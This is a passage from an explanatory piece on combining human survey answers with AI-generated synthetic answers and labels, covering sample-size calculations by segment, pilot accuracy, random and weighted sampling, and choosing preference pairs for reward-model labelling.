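Corrected labels, like corrected surveys, can be unreliable when the AI's errors differ between groups. If the AI judge is right about younger customers but wrong about older ones, a single correction applied to everyone will be wrong for both groups.

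### How many human answers, and from whom

Tigre and Souto decline to name a minimum number of human answers, because it depends on how much answers vary, how many people reply and which groups the company wants to know about. For a simple average from a random sample, the formulas above give a rough guide. If answers have a standard deviation of $s$ and the company wants a 95% margin of error of $m$, it needs about

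$$n = (1-\rho^2)\left(\frac{1.96\,s}{m}\right)^2$$

human answers. With a standard deviation of 1 point and a margin of 0.1 points, the numbers are:

| Correlation across people | For one overall average | For each of five segments separately |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic answers | 384 | 1,920 |
| 0.2 | 369 | 1,845 |
| 0.5 | 288 | 1,440 |
| 0.7 | 196 | 980 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the synthetic panel replaces about 15 interviews, and those interviews may cost less than the panel. The number of human answers a company needs depends far more on the number of segments than on the quality of the model. A few hundred answers are enough for one overall figure, but a company that plans to treat five groups differently needs that many from each group or must accept wider margins of error.

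The company won't know the correlation in advance, and a small pilot may not measure it accurately. With 50 people, a true correlation of 0.2 could easily be measured as zero or 0.4. A pilot of that size is enough to identify a model that is very good at telling customers apart, but not to decide whether a mediocre one is worth using.

The company should draw the human sample at random from its full customer list, not just from customers who volunteer reviews or answer every survey. It should invite extra people from small segments that matter to the decision, and record everyone it invites. When it calculates the overall average, it can weight each of these segments to its true share of customers. It should also phone a random selection of those who didn't reply. If they are less satisfied than those who did, the replies overstate customer satisfaction, an error that synthetic data would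 not have revealed.

For preference labels, the company can also choose which pairs people label. Liu and colleagues explain that a comparison is most useful for training a reward model when its outcome is uncertain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pair that splits people evenly is about five times as informative as a similar pair on which 95% agree. But if the company picks pairs this way, it has to record each pair's chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly, because the correction assumes a random sample.

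The people in the human sample must also give their own answers. If 10% of the 200 people in the first example had pasted in replies that matched the synthetic answers, the measured gap would have been about 0.36 instead of 0.4. The correction would then have left part of the model's error in place, and no one could have detected this from the numbers.

Finally, the correction applies only to questions the company thought to ask. The shop can't use a corrected average of 3.5 to find out why customers hesitate. In the earlier example, 60 of 1,000 buyers had a broken hinge, so a random sample of 200 would include about 12 of them. An open question at the end of the survey would give those buyers a chance to mention the hinge.
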